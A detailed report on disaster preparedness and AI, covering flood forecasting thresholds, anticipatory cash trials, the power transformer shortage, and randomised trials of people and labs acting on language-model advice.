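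Suppose a charity can spend $50,000 to move the livestock and belongings of 1,000 families out of a flood plain, which saves $200,000 worth of property if a flood comes. The move is worth its cost when the chance of a flood is above 50,000 / 200,000, or 25%, so the charity should act on a forecast of 40% but not on one of 15%.

If the 40% forecasts are accurate, four out of ten are followed by floods and six are false alarms. Acting on all ten costs $500,000, including $300,000 for the false alarms, and saves $800,000, for a net gain of $300,000.

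A perfect forecast would let the charity act only before the four real floods, raising the net gain to $600,000. If an extra day's notice let the families also bring in a harvest, so that acting saved $300,000 per flood at the same cost, the net gain would be $700,000 even with the original 40% forecasts. In this example, a forecaster who could offer only one of these improvements should offer the extra day, as long as the families can find enough labour and lorries to use it.

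The rule works only if the forecast probabilities are accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the NHC's two-day probabilities of a storm forming in the Atlantic were generally accurate, but that storms formed more often than its low seven-day probabilities implied. The rule also assumes that a false alarm does no harm beyond the money spent on it. If false alarms led half the families to ignore the next warning while the charity still paid for all the lorries, acting would save only $100,000 per flood. The threshold would then rise to 50%, so the charity should no longer act on a 40% forecast.

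Governments and households can make different decisions from the same forecast. For a government, C is mostly buses and lost working days, and L includes lives, so it should order an evacuation at a low probability. For the plumber in Port Royal, C also includes nights in a shelter he dislikes and perhaps the theft of his belongings. Cleaner and safer shelters would lower his threshold for leaving, and might persuade more people like him to leave than a more accurate forecast of the storm's track would.

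Spending in stages is another way to follow the rule. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies approved 80,000 Swiss francs for the Jamaica Red Cross one day after the request and five days before Melissa's landfall, then increased the sum to 1 million francs after the storm (IFRC, *DREF Operational Update*, 2025). The early money was 8% of the total, which limited the loss if Melissa had turned out to sea but also meant volunteers could do less beforehand.

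### Trials of help before a flood

Researchers have tested whether such anticipatory action works, mostly by studying cash payments. In 2017 the Red Cross gave about $60 each to 1,039 poor households in Bangladesh before a flood peaked. *Household-level effects of providing forecast-based cash in anticipation of extreme weather events* (Gros et al., 2019) reports a survey of 390 households, some of which had received the money. The recipients ate better, borrowed less at high interest and reported less stress. The study did not show that they lost fewer possessions.

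In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that received nothing. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later.

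Neither study randomly chose who got the money, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Both also compared cash with no cash, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The International Rescue Committee designed a 2022 trial in north-east Nigeria to measure this, paying some households before the floods and others afterwards. Those paid early took more steps to protect themselves, as expected, since the others did not yet have the money.

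The two Bangladesh programmes relied on conventional river forecasts. *Forecasting Fate* (Jagnani and Pande, 2024) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Bihar that used Google's AI flood forecasts. Local volunteers passed the alerts on in some villages but not in others. Households in the villages with volunteers were more likely to hear of a flood in time and had lower medical costs afterwards. The trial tested the volunteers more than the AI, because the forecasts covered both groups of villages.

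All these programmes depended on work done before the forecast. The World Food Programme could pay 23,434 households within days because it had already agreed on a trigger, arranged the funding and listed the recipients. AI could speed up some of that work, such as by using satellite images or phone records to find poor households. But a family without a mobile-money account can't receive the transfer, and cash is of little use if the shops have nothing to sell.

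### Supplies already in Nepal

Flash floods hit central Nepal on 26 August 2026 after a surge of water came down a river from Tibet. According to WHO's *2026 Rasuwa flash floods* (2026), the cause may have been an ice avalanche that temporarily dammed a river upstream. If so, even a perfect rainfall forecast would not have predicted the floods. Warning people would have required instruments on the glacier or river and a fast way to pass the alert across the border.

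Health workers therefore had to rely on what was already nearby. Within hours, WHO sent tents and an emergency health kit with enough supplies for nearly 10,000 people for three months, according to The Himalayan Times' *WHO releases $150,000 for Nepal flood response*. WHO's director-general also mentioned 10,000 masks, gloves and hand sanitisers in a statement quoted in IANS's *WHO scales up response in Nepal, releases USD 150,000 funding* (2026). Neither report describes where the goods were stored, but supplies that leave within hours must already be packed and nearby. The health ministry opened its emergency centre the same day and sent medical teams from Kathmandu, according to Nepal's Health Emergency Operation Centre (2026).

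Supplies from further away took much longer. The American charity Direct Relief (2026) sent more than 14 tons of medical aid from California on 2 September, seven days after the flood. Two days earlier, it was still preparing a 21-ton shipment (Cooper, 2026, *Nepal Flash Floods*). It probably spent some of that week finding out what Nepali health workers needed, and the aid still had to cross the Pacific and clear customs.

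UNICEF's *From warehouses to families in need* (2026) describes the agency's advance stocks as "a critical head start" but not enough for the growing response. The World Food Programme's *WFP scales up response in Nepal as remote communities remain isolated* (2026) reports that the agency distributed food within hours, but damaged roads and destroyed infrastructure still isolated some communities. Storing supplies in Kathmandu avoids the flight from California, but responders still have to get them the last few kilometres up a valley. Keeping small stocks in the valleys would shorten that trip too, though a flood might wash some of them away.

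### Longer warnings or fuller depots

Storing goods in a local depot usually saves more time than ordering them when a storm is forecast. If a shipment takes ten days and organisers order it as soon as a five-day forecast appears, it arrives five days after the storm. If AI extends the forecast by a day, the shipment arrives four days after the storm. A depot can cut the wait to hours, and it also helps when nobody foresaw the hazard, as in Nepal. Ordering when a hurricane is forecast also risks further delay, because ports and airports close before the storm arrives.

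A longer warning helps more when people have to be moved, because stored food and medicine can't replace the time to leave. The extra hours matter most when an action takes slightly longer than the present warning allows. A hospital that needs 36 hours to transfer its patients gains much more when reliable notice grows from 30 hours to 40 than when it grows from 60 to 70. In Texas, a few more hours would have moved the decision from the middle of the night to the evening. Jamaica had five days of warning. The people calling for transport on the last morning would probably have gained more from buses sent the day before than from a sixth day of warning.

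Each of the two investments also makes the other more useful. A relief agency can use a three-day forecast to decide which depot to empty and which to move out of the storm's path, but only if the depots are stocked. Forecasts are cheaper to share, since another country can use them at almost no extra cost, while every depot needs rent, staff and fresh stock each year. A country that already receives good forecasts will therefore often gain more by spending its own money on sirens, buses, shelters and supplies.

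## Replacing power transformers after grid damage

A utility that loses a large power transformer in a storm may wait more than two years for a new one, because manufacturers build most of them to order and already have long queues. Relief supplies such as tents and medicines are much faster to replace, and an agency can do it within days.

### What a large power transformer does

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. It has two coils of wire around a steel core. Current in the first coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and this changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has 20 times as many turns as the first, the voltage is 20 times as high and the current a twentieth as large. The heat lost in a power line is proportional to the square of the current, so the line loses only 1/400 as much heat at the higher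 voltage.

Power stations raise the voltage before sending electricity over long distances, and substations lower it again near the customers. The United States has 60 to 80 million small distribution transformers on poles and in street cabinets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). Losing one affects relatively few people, while a large power transformer serves many thousands of customers.

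A large transformer has to match the voltages at its substation, the load it will carry and the space available. Each utility also writes its own specifications (Gordon, 2026, *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*). A spare from one utility may therefore be useless to its neighbour. Utility Dive, a trade news site, cites a count of more than 80,000 types of transformer, large and small, in the US power system.

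### From order to operation

The utility first writes a specification, collects bids and picks a manufacturer. Engineers then design the core, windings, insulation and cooling, and the utility approves the drawings. AI could probably speed up this stage more than any other, because the work consists of calculations, drawings and comparisons.

The manufacturer also has to obtain grain-oriented electrical steel for the core. Steelmakers roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. Only one company makes it in the United States. Manufacturers have to wait for other parts too. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports lead times of two years for bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the transformer's tank wall.

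Workers stack thin sheets of steel to form the core, then wind paper-wrapped copper into coils, largely by hand. Paper holds moisture, which weakens the insulation, so they heat the coils in a vacuum chamber for days. They then lower the core and coils into a tank and fill it with oil. Engineers test the transformer at voltages well above normal, including surges that imitate lightning. If it fails a test, workers may have to take it apart.

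A finished transformer can weigh 100 to 400 tonnes. Hauliers drain the oil, remove the outer parts and carry the rest by ship, special railway wagon or multi-axle road trailer. Engineers have to check the bridges along the way, and the authorities have to permit the route. At the substation, crews refit the parts, refill the oil and test the transformer again, which usually takes weeks.

### A queue of two and a half years

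In June 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported waits of two to four years for power transformers, and five years at one American factory. Its report, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, also includes average lead times from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, whose 2025 figures appear in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* and Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada’s Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) give more recent estimates.

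| Date | What the figure covers | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, US average | about 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers, US average | 120 weeks |
| Mid-2025 | Large power transformers, US average | 128 weeks |
| Mid-2025 | Transformers that connect power stations, US average | 144 weeks |
| October 2026 | Large power transformers, Canada | 2–4 years |
| November 2026 | Transformers, US average | 2.5 years (130 weeks) |

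In 2021 the whole process took about 50 weeks, and the work itself has probably not become much slower since. If so, roughly 78 of the 128 weeks it took in mid-2025, or 61%, were extra waiting for a production slot or materials.

Wood Mackenzie estimated that the US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025, and that their prices had risen 77% since 2019. The Congressional Research Service cites official data showing a rise of roughly 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024. Consumer prices rose about 21% over those years, so the official figure is about 70% before inflation, fairly close to Wood Mackenzie's.

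Data centres have lengthened the queue, though it is unclear by how much. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) compare the equipment the US grid will need with the materials manufacturers are likely to get. They find no shortage of grid transformers up to 2030 with moderate growth, but a 14.5% shortfall in 2030 if electricity use, data centres and electric vehicles all grow faster.

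*US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), a news article on the same research, reports that data centres account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortages of grid equipment. Most of this effect is presumably indirect, because equipment inside data centres and car-charging stations makes up only about 15% of the 2030 shortage in the high-growth scenario. The rest must be in the power plants and grid connections that supply customers.

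The model may understate the problem for utilities. Yao and Dvorkin estimate shortages from materials rather than factory space, and they find no shortage in 2025, when Wood Mackenzie reported a 30% deficit. They also assume that scarce materials go to grid transformers first. Dvorkin told Trapnell that in practice utilities have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for faster delivery. AI's demand for electricity has probably lengthened the wait for transformers by more than AI design tools have shortened it.

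### What could destroy several at once

A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives slowly changing currents through long power lines and into transformers. These currents magnetise the core too strongly, and stray magnetism can then overheat the windings. In March 1989 such a storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for about nine hours. Recovery was quick because most of the equipment survived. The same storm ruined a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant's owner was lucky to find a suitable spare from a cancelled power station and installed it about six weeks after the storm.

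Experts disagree about how many transformers a stronger storm would destroy. A 2010 study by the consultancy Metatech estimated that more than 300 large American transformers were at risk. In 2012 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, concluded that a collapse like Quebec's was more likely than the loss of hundreds of transformers.

In April 2013 attackers fired more than 100 rifle rounds at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers, which leaked oil and overheated. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but the utility needed 27 days to repair the substation. If the transformers had been beyond repair, replacing them could have taken years.

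Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A cyberattack that destroyed equipment would be much harder to recover from. GAO has warned that such attacks can damage transformers or disable the physical security around them, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

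The war in Ukraine has done far more damage. Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's grid in October 2022, and the United Nations Development Programme counted more than 40 of 94 crucial high-voltage transformers damaged or destroyed by the following spring. Many Ukrainian lines run at 330 or 750 kilovolts, Soviet-era standards that few Western grids share, so most foreign spares did not fit. Lithuania, which also uses 330 kilovolts, donated a matching unit. Ukraine's grid operator rationed electricity through scheduled blackouts, and crews built walls of stone-filled cages and concrete around surviving transformers.

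### Shared spares and reserves

American utilities set up the Spare Transformer Equipment Program in 2006. Members keep an agreed number of spares and must sell them to a member that loses transformers in a terrorist attack, if the president declares an emergency. A solar storm would not trigger that obligation. Grid Assurance, a company utilities founded later, stores spares for subscribers in its own warehouses and covers more kinds of disaster. But GAO found in 2023 that the cost of buying and transporting large transformers kept some utilities from holding spares.

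A lighter design can make a spare transformer more useful. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners tested an emergency transformer divided into three units. Lorries took the units from St Louis to Houston, where crews had them running in less than a week. The test showed how quickly a suitable spare can be put into service once it exists, but manufacturing the units had taken much longer.

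Several proposals would have the US government create a "virtual reserve". The Congressional Research Service describes a version for distribution transformers in which the government sets a yearly quota and buys the shortfall if other customers order less than that. According to Utility Dive, the government would probably sell its stock when prices were high. Like purchase commitments under the Defense Production Act, the quota would make expanding a factory less risky.

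A virtual reserve might add little stock during a shortage, because orders would already exceed the quota and the government would buy nothing. Gordon also doubts that the government could create a useful reserve of such varied products. He recommends simplifying designs and helping smaller utilities join the industry's sharing schemes.

The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) lets the US energy secretary use the act's Title III funding powers for grid equipment, including transformers and the steel for their cores, but it does not itself commit any money.

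### How long until the last one is replaced

Suppose a disaster destroys 24 large transformers in a region whose utilities hold six spares that fit, so they have to order the other 18. Factories start six transformers of this type a month, and other customers have booked every production slot for the next 20 months. After that, the region gets two slots a month.

Specification and design take four months, and can happen while the utilities wait for a slot. Each transformer then takes seven months to build and test and two to transport and install. The time until the last replacement is

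longer of design and queue + (units ordered ÷ slots per month) + 9 months.

This gives 20 + 18/2 + 9 = 38 months. A single order would take 29.5 months, or 128 weeks, which matches the mid-2025 average. Crews can install a spare within two months.

The last column below adds up the months that each of the 24 transformers is missing, because the date of the final replacement doesn't show when the others are replaced.

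| Change | Last one replaced | Total transformer-months missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 months | 624 |
| AI makes design instantaneous | 38 months | 624 |
| Six more spares | 35 months | 414 |
| Priority for every slot | 16 months | 282 |
| Priority and instantaneous design | 12 months | 210 |
| Priority and interchangeable transformers | 5 months | 84 |

Even if AI could design a replacement transformer instantly, it would not arrive sooner, because the four months of design work fit within the 20-month queue. If the order gets priority and skips the queue, design time does delay delivery, and AI could save up to four months.

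Six more spares bring the last replacement forward by only three months, but they reduce the total time places go without a transformer, added up across all of them, by a third. This is because six places get a replacement within two months instead of waiting about three years.

Priority helps most if transformers built for other customers are also suitable. The region could then receive the next 18 to leave the factories and have them installed in five months, with three months for production and two for transport and installation. This is a stronger reason to adopt standard designs than the drafting time they would save.

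In practice, the US government could not give the region every slot. About 80% of the country's large power transformers are imported, according to the Climate Leadership Council, and an American priority order does not bind a factory in South Korea. If only a fifth of the slots were in the United States, the last replacement would arrive after 28 months instead of 16, even with priority. Some customers pushed back in the queue might need their transformers for a hospital district or a water plant.

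Trade policy could make foreign supply less reliable. In August 2026, President Trump declared an emergency and moved to block some foreign-made grid equipment (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Manufacturers asked for clearer rules, particularly on software and digital products. Gordon argues that such restrictions should distinguish parts that can communicate remotely from steel cores and copper windings, which don't pose a comparable risk.

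### What AI can do while factories build

Immediately after the damage, AI can help find ways to run the grid with fewer transformers. Operators can open and close switches to send power along other lines, as they did at Metcalf. A program can test thousands of switch settings in simulation and suggest ones that avoid overloading the remaining equipment. If there still isn't enough capacity, it can work out which loads to restore first, such as hospitals, water pumps and the compressors that supply gas power stations. People still have to set those priorities, and crews have to reach any switch that operators cannot control remotely.

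The clearest measurements come from older automation on local power lines. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported on systems that locate a fault, isolate it and reroute power around it. In the best cases, they reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by 45% and the total minutes without power by 51%. But the systems followed largely fixed rules and handled faults such as fallen branches, which left most of the grid intact, so the results show little about how well AI would cope with the loss of 24 large transformers.

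Software can also help the surviving transformers carry more power. A transformer's official limit assumes fairly warm weather, so on a cold day the transformer can carry more power before its windings overheat. Dynamic transformer rating calculates the limit at any given moment from temperature and load. Yao and Dvorkin assume this would reduce the number of new transformers needed by 10%, which cuts the 2030 gap in their high-growth scenario from 14.5% to 5.0%. The result is modelled, and no one has yet measured a reduction that large across the US grid.

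Suppose the region in the worked example had 200 similar transformers before the disaster. The 176 still working would have 88% of the original capacity, and raising the limit on each by 10% would bring that to about 97%. But spare capacity in one city cannot supply another if the lines between them are full. Running transformers too hot also ages their insulation, so operators could end up needing more replacements.

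Predicting failures is a slower way to help. When a transformer's oil and paper insulation break down, they release gases such as hydrogen and acetylene. Sensors can measure these gases, and a program can learn which patterns tend to come before a failure, though this wouldn't predict a missile strike. A utility would need about 128 weeks' warning to have a new transformer ready in time, but a shorter warning still lets it reduce the load, repair the unit or bring a spare closer.

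### Standard designs and faster factories

The strongest evidence that a severe transformer shortage can ease comes from distribution transformers. The wait for them was about two years according to a February 2024 report, and 30 weeks by the second quarter of 2025 according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Distribution transformers are smaller than power transformers and manufacturers make over a million a year, so factories can expand production of them more easily.

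Some sellers deny that there is a shortage of large units. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He blames utilities' approved-supplier lists for keeping out cheaper and faster manufacturers. Tarver earns a commission on what he sells, and the magazine could not confirm how widely his claim holds. A utility could test it by asking him for a binding offer. If he is right, AI might save months by finding overlooked factories and helping utilities check them.

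Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open a bigger plant in Virginia by 2028. If production doubled in the worked example, existing orders would clear in ten months instead of 20, and the region would get four slots a month. The last replacement would arrive after about 23.5 months instead of 38. If automation halved the seven months of building and testing but factories started units at the same rate as before, that would cut only 3.5 months from the original 38.

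RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* concludes that announced factory expansions will not close the gap between transformer supply and demand in 2030, partly because manufacturers are wary of expanding after earlier booms ended in a collapse of orders. Gordon also expects the shortage to last through 2030. Automation could reduce the need for scarce skilled winders, but unusual designs are harder to automate, so designs would probably have to be standardized first.

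Factories also need more materials. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that copper will run short first, from 2027. Giving makers of grid equipment 6.75% more copper would reduce the overall equipment shortage in 2030 only from 28.5% to 26.0%, they estimate, because steel would then become the limit. These estimates are uncertain because they infer the supply of materials from data on the wider electrical industry. But even a fully automated transformer factory would have to wait for steel, and new steel mills also take years to build.

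## Trials of people and machines carrying out AI instructions

It is hard to tell how much AI advice changed what people did in a real outbreak or hurricane, because nobody can rerun the event without the advice. Researchers can measure this on a smaller scale in trials, where they give the advice to some people and not to others, usually at random, and compare how the two groups perform. They have now run large trials of this kind with members of the public, laboratory beginners and clinic staff.

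These trials used language models, the programs behind chatbots, from 2024 and 2025. Newer models give better advice, so the results are a poor guide to the quality of AI advice today. They are more useful for showing what happens when somebody has to act on advice.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A chatbot could in principle tell millions of people at once whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how well this works with 1,298 UK adults recruited between August and October 2024. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to name medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.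 Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to join a comparison group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the comparison group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

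| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | under 35% | under 45% |
| People without them | at most 48% | no significant difference from people using the models |

People did worse at naming a relevant condition with a chatbot than without one. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the 48% is calculated from that ratio.

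Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but in conversations with participants they named one only about 69% of the time. Many users left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also misinterpreted some messages.

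A larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. Relevant conditions came up in 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of users' final answers. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at choosing from the model's suggestions.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

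Choosing an action matters more in an emergency, and there the models' own mistakes were probably a bigger problem than lost information. A user who described everything and followed the model's advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly 44% of the time. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and they could recover some of the missing symptoms by asking questions, as a doctor does. It is less clear that they would get users to act on the right suggestion.

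Developers cannot easily check this without real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. The trial also ended once participants had decided what to do, so they did not have to find a way to reach the hospital, and they were not in pain or afraid when they made the decision.

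### Beginners in a laboratory

A person can know every step of a procedure and still fail at it, because some know-how is hard to write down. People usually learn this tacit skill by watching others and practising. If AI could replace that training, a country might staff its laboratories much faster during an epidemic, but it could also help people who want to cause an epidemic.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked on five biology tasks without an instructor. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

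The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

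The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models in the trial probably helped a little and are unlikely to have made beginners three times as successful.

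AI did save time on one task, growing cells, where participants who had it succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. In the trial, a wrong request caused little delay because the researchers had the materials in stock. In an emergency, the delay could be much longer. If a part takes six weeks to arrive, ordering it three days sooner saves three days, but ordering the wrong part could lose six weeks.

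Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. By the end, AI users had become less confident that the models had helped them, while people without AI had become more confident that AI would have helped.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report another obstacle besides tacit skill: the models often gave participants wrong advice. A beginner may not notice such an error until the experiment fails days later. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger benefit.

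Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. One of the trial's organisers notes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that a leading 2025 model outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, as in the Oxford trial.

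There is also some evidence of larger gains in real laboratories. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, though writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. The institute also reported, based on its internal studies, that beginners with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

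A large randomised trial with 2026 models would give the clearest answer. Active Site, the group behind the eight-week trial, expected data in 2026 from a new study of beginners, according to MATS's *Active Site*, but no results seem to have appeared. Earlier bench trials had only eight and ten participants, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

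Hong and colleagues measured how quickly participants could use a fully equipped laboratory. They did not test whether participants could set one up or buy supplies, so even a strong result would leave out much of what an emergency laboratory needs.

### Clinic staff in Kenya

Trained staff are better able to recognise bad advice, and they can act on good advice at once. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Since January 2025, some of these officers have used a version of a tool called AI Consult that reads their notes during each visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a possible danger. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it.

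Michigan Public (2026) describes one officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medicine, and the child may need surgery. The alert was useful because Njeri could examine the child immediately and refer him to a specialist.

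Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its officers. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown but kept them hidden. Independent doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then checked the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

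| | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, tool visible | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| The same, alerts hidden | 35–40% at the start | stayed at 40% |
| Fewer diagnostic errors with the tool | 6% | 16% |
| Fewer treatment errors with the tool | 4% | 13% |

The tool made little difference at first because officers often did not see the alerts in time or did not act on them. The system slowed when many officers used it at once, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was awkward to change the prescription. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached officers to write notes during the visit, chose someone at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed officers how their use of the alerts compared with their peers'. The underlying model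 remained GPT-4o, which Penda had chosen partly for its speed, having found that a quick answer was more useful than a slightly better one that came too late.

The error rates come from written notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The doctors who graded the notes also disagreed fairly often. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped analyse it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that many errors remained, with graders finding treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

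A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and counted the patients whose treatment failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated effect of the tool was a 23% reduction in the odds of failure, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients recover, though a modest benefit is possible. But officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

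Treatment failed for so few patients that even a useful tool could have lowered the number only slightly. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also gave officers no incentives to follow the advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed only 20% of the sample and partly followed 57%. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

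Across both groups, officers classified 3,025 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, but only 166 of them (5.5%) had a diabetes test. Even a program that identified every patient at risk would not have improved their health unless more of them were then tested and treated.

The advice cost about four US cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In an epidemic, a similar tool might remind clinic staff to isolate a patient or send a sample, but it would need a quick way to add new guidance about the disease.

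### Emergency plans judged as text

The evidence available to planners is much weaker. *RESPONSE* (2025), a set of questions about natural disasters, compares advice from two language models with advice from people. Human judges preferred the models' answers in 37% of cases on questions about immediate action and 58% on questions about the longer term. This is discouraging for emergencies, although newer models might do better. Common automatic scores did not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

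*CrisiText* (2025) tests whether models can write emergency warnings. It measures how closely the warnings match reference messages and uses another language model to grade them. Neither method shows whether a frightened reader would understand the warning and leave.

None of these evaluations checks a plan against real stocks, vehicles and staff, and published tests that do so are hard to find. A well-written plan can still contain errors that only a driver or depot manager would notice. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that models may produce evacuation routes that don't exist or send resources to the wrong places.

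Suppose an evacuation plan has to move 6,000 people in 12 hours on 50-seat buses. If a round trip takes two hours, each bus can make six trips and carry 300 people, so 20 buses are enough. If a landslip has closed the main road and the round trip takes five hours, each bus can make only two trips, so the evacuation needs 60 buses. A judge who didn't know about the landslip might give full marks to a plan that used 20.

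AI could do this arithmetic instantly if it had data on which roads were open and which buses had drivers. Emergency agencies could test such a planner fairly cheaply in an exercise. One team would plan with AI and another without it, and depot managers and transport officers would then mark everything in each plan that they could not supply. The agencies could also count the hours until the first lorry left. The closest example from a real emergency is the Ebola forecasting tool LOVS, but its developer showed only that its recommendations resembled UNICEF's later plan.

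### An automated laboratory

Machines carry out instructions without persuasion and repeat them exactly. In an automated laboratory, robots move samples between instruments that mix, warm and measure them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to such a laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. They aimed to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

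GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein, and a program checked that a laboratory's robots could carry them out with the available ingredients. The robots mixed the recipes in plastic plates with 384 wells and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 reached in the best earlier study, and the yield rose by 27%.

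People still did much of the work, preparing the ingredients and loading and unloading the machines. In the first round, identical recipes gave very different results, partly because some liquids were hard for the robots to dispense accurately. The results became much more consistent after the team changed the liquids and tested them by hand. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 further ingredients. The team bought those that were on sale, but most of the suggested enzymes were not.

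It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the team improved the bacterial extract, changed the DNA that codes for the protein, and gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the earlier record. Results then improved sharply, and any of these changes could have contributed.

The record came from tests in small tubes that people ran by hand. The cheapest recipe produced about 3 grams of protein per litre in those tubes but only 0.3 grams in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. A factory would have to test the recipe again in a large tank. The study also covered only one test protein, and its researchers work for the two companies that built the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

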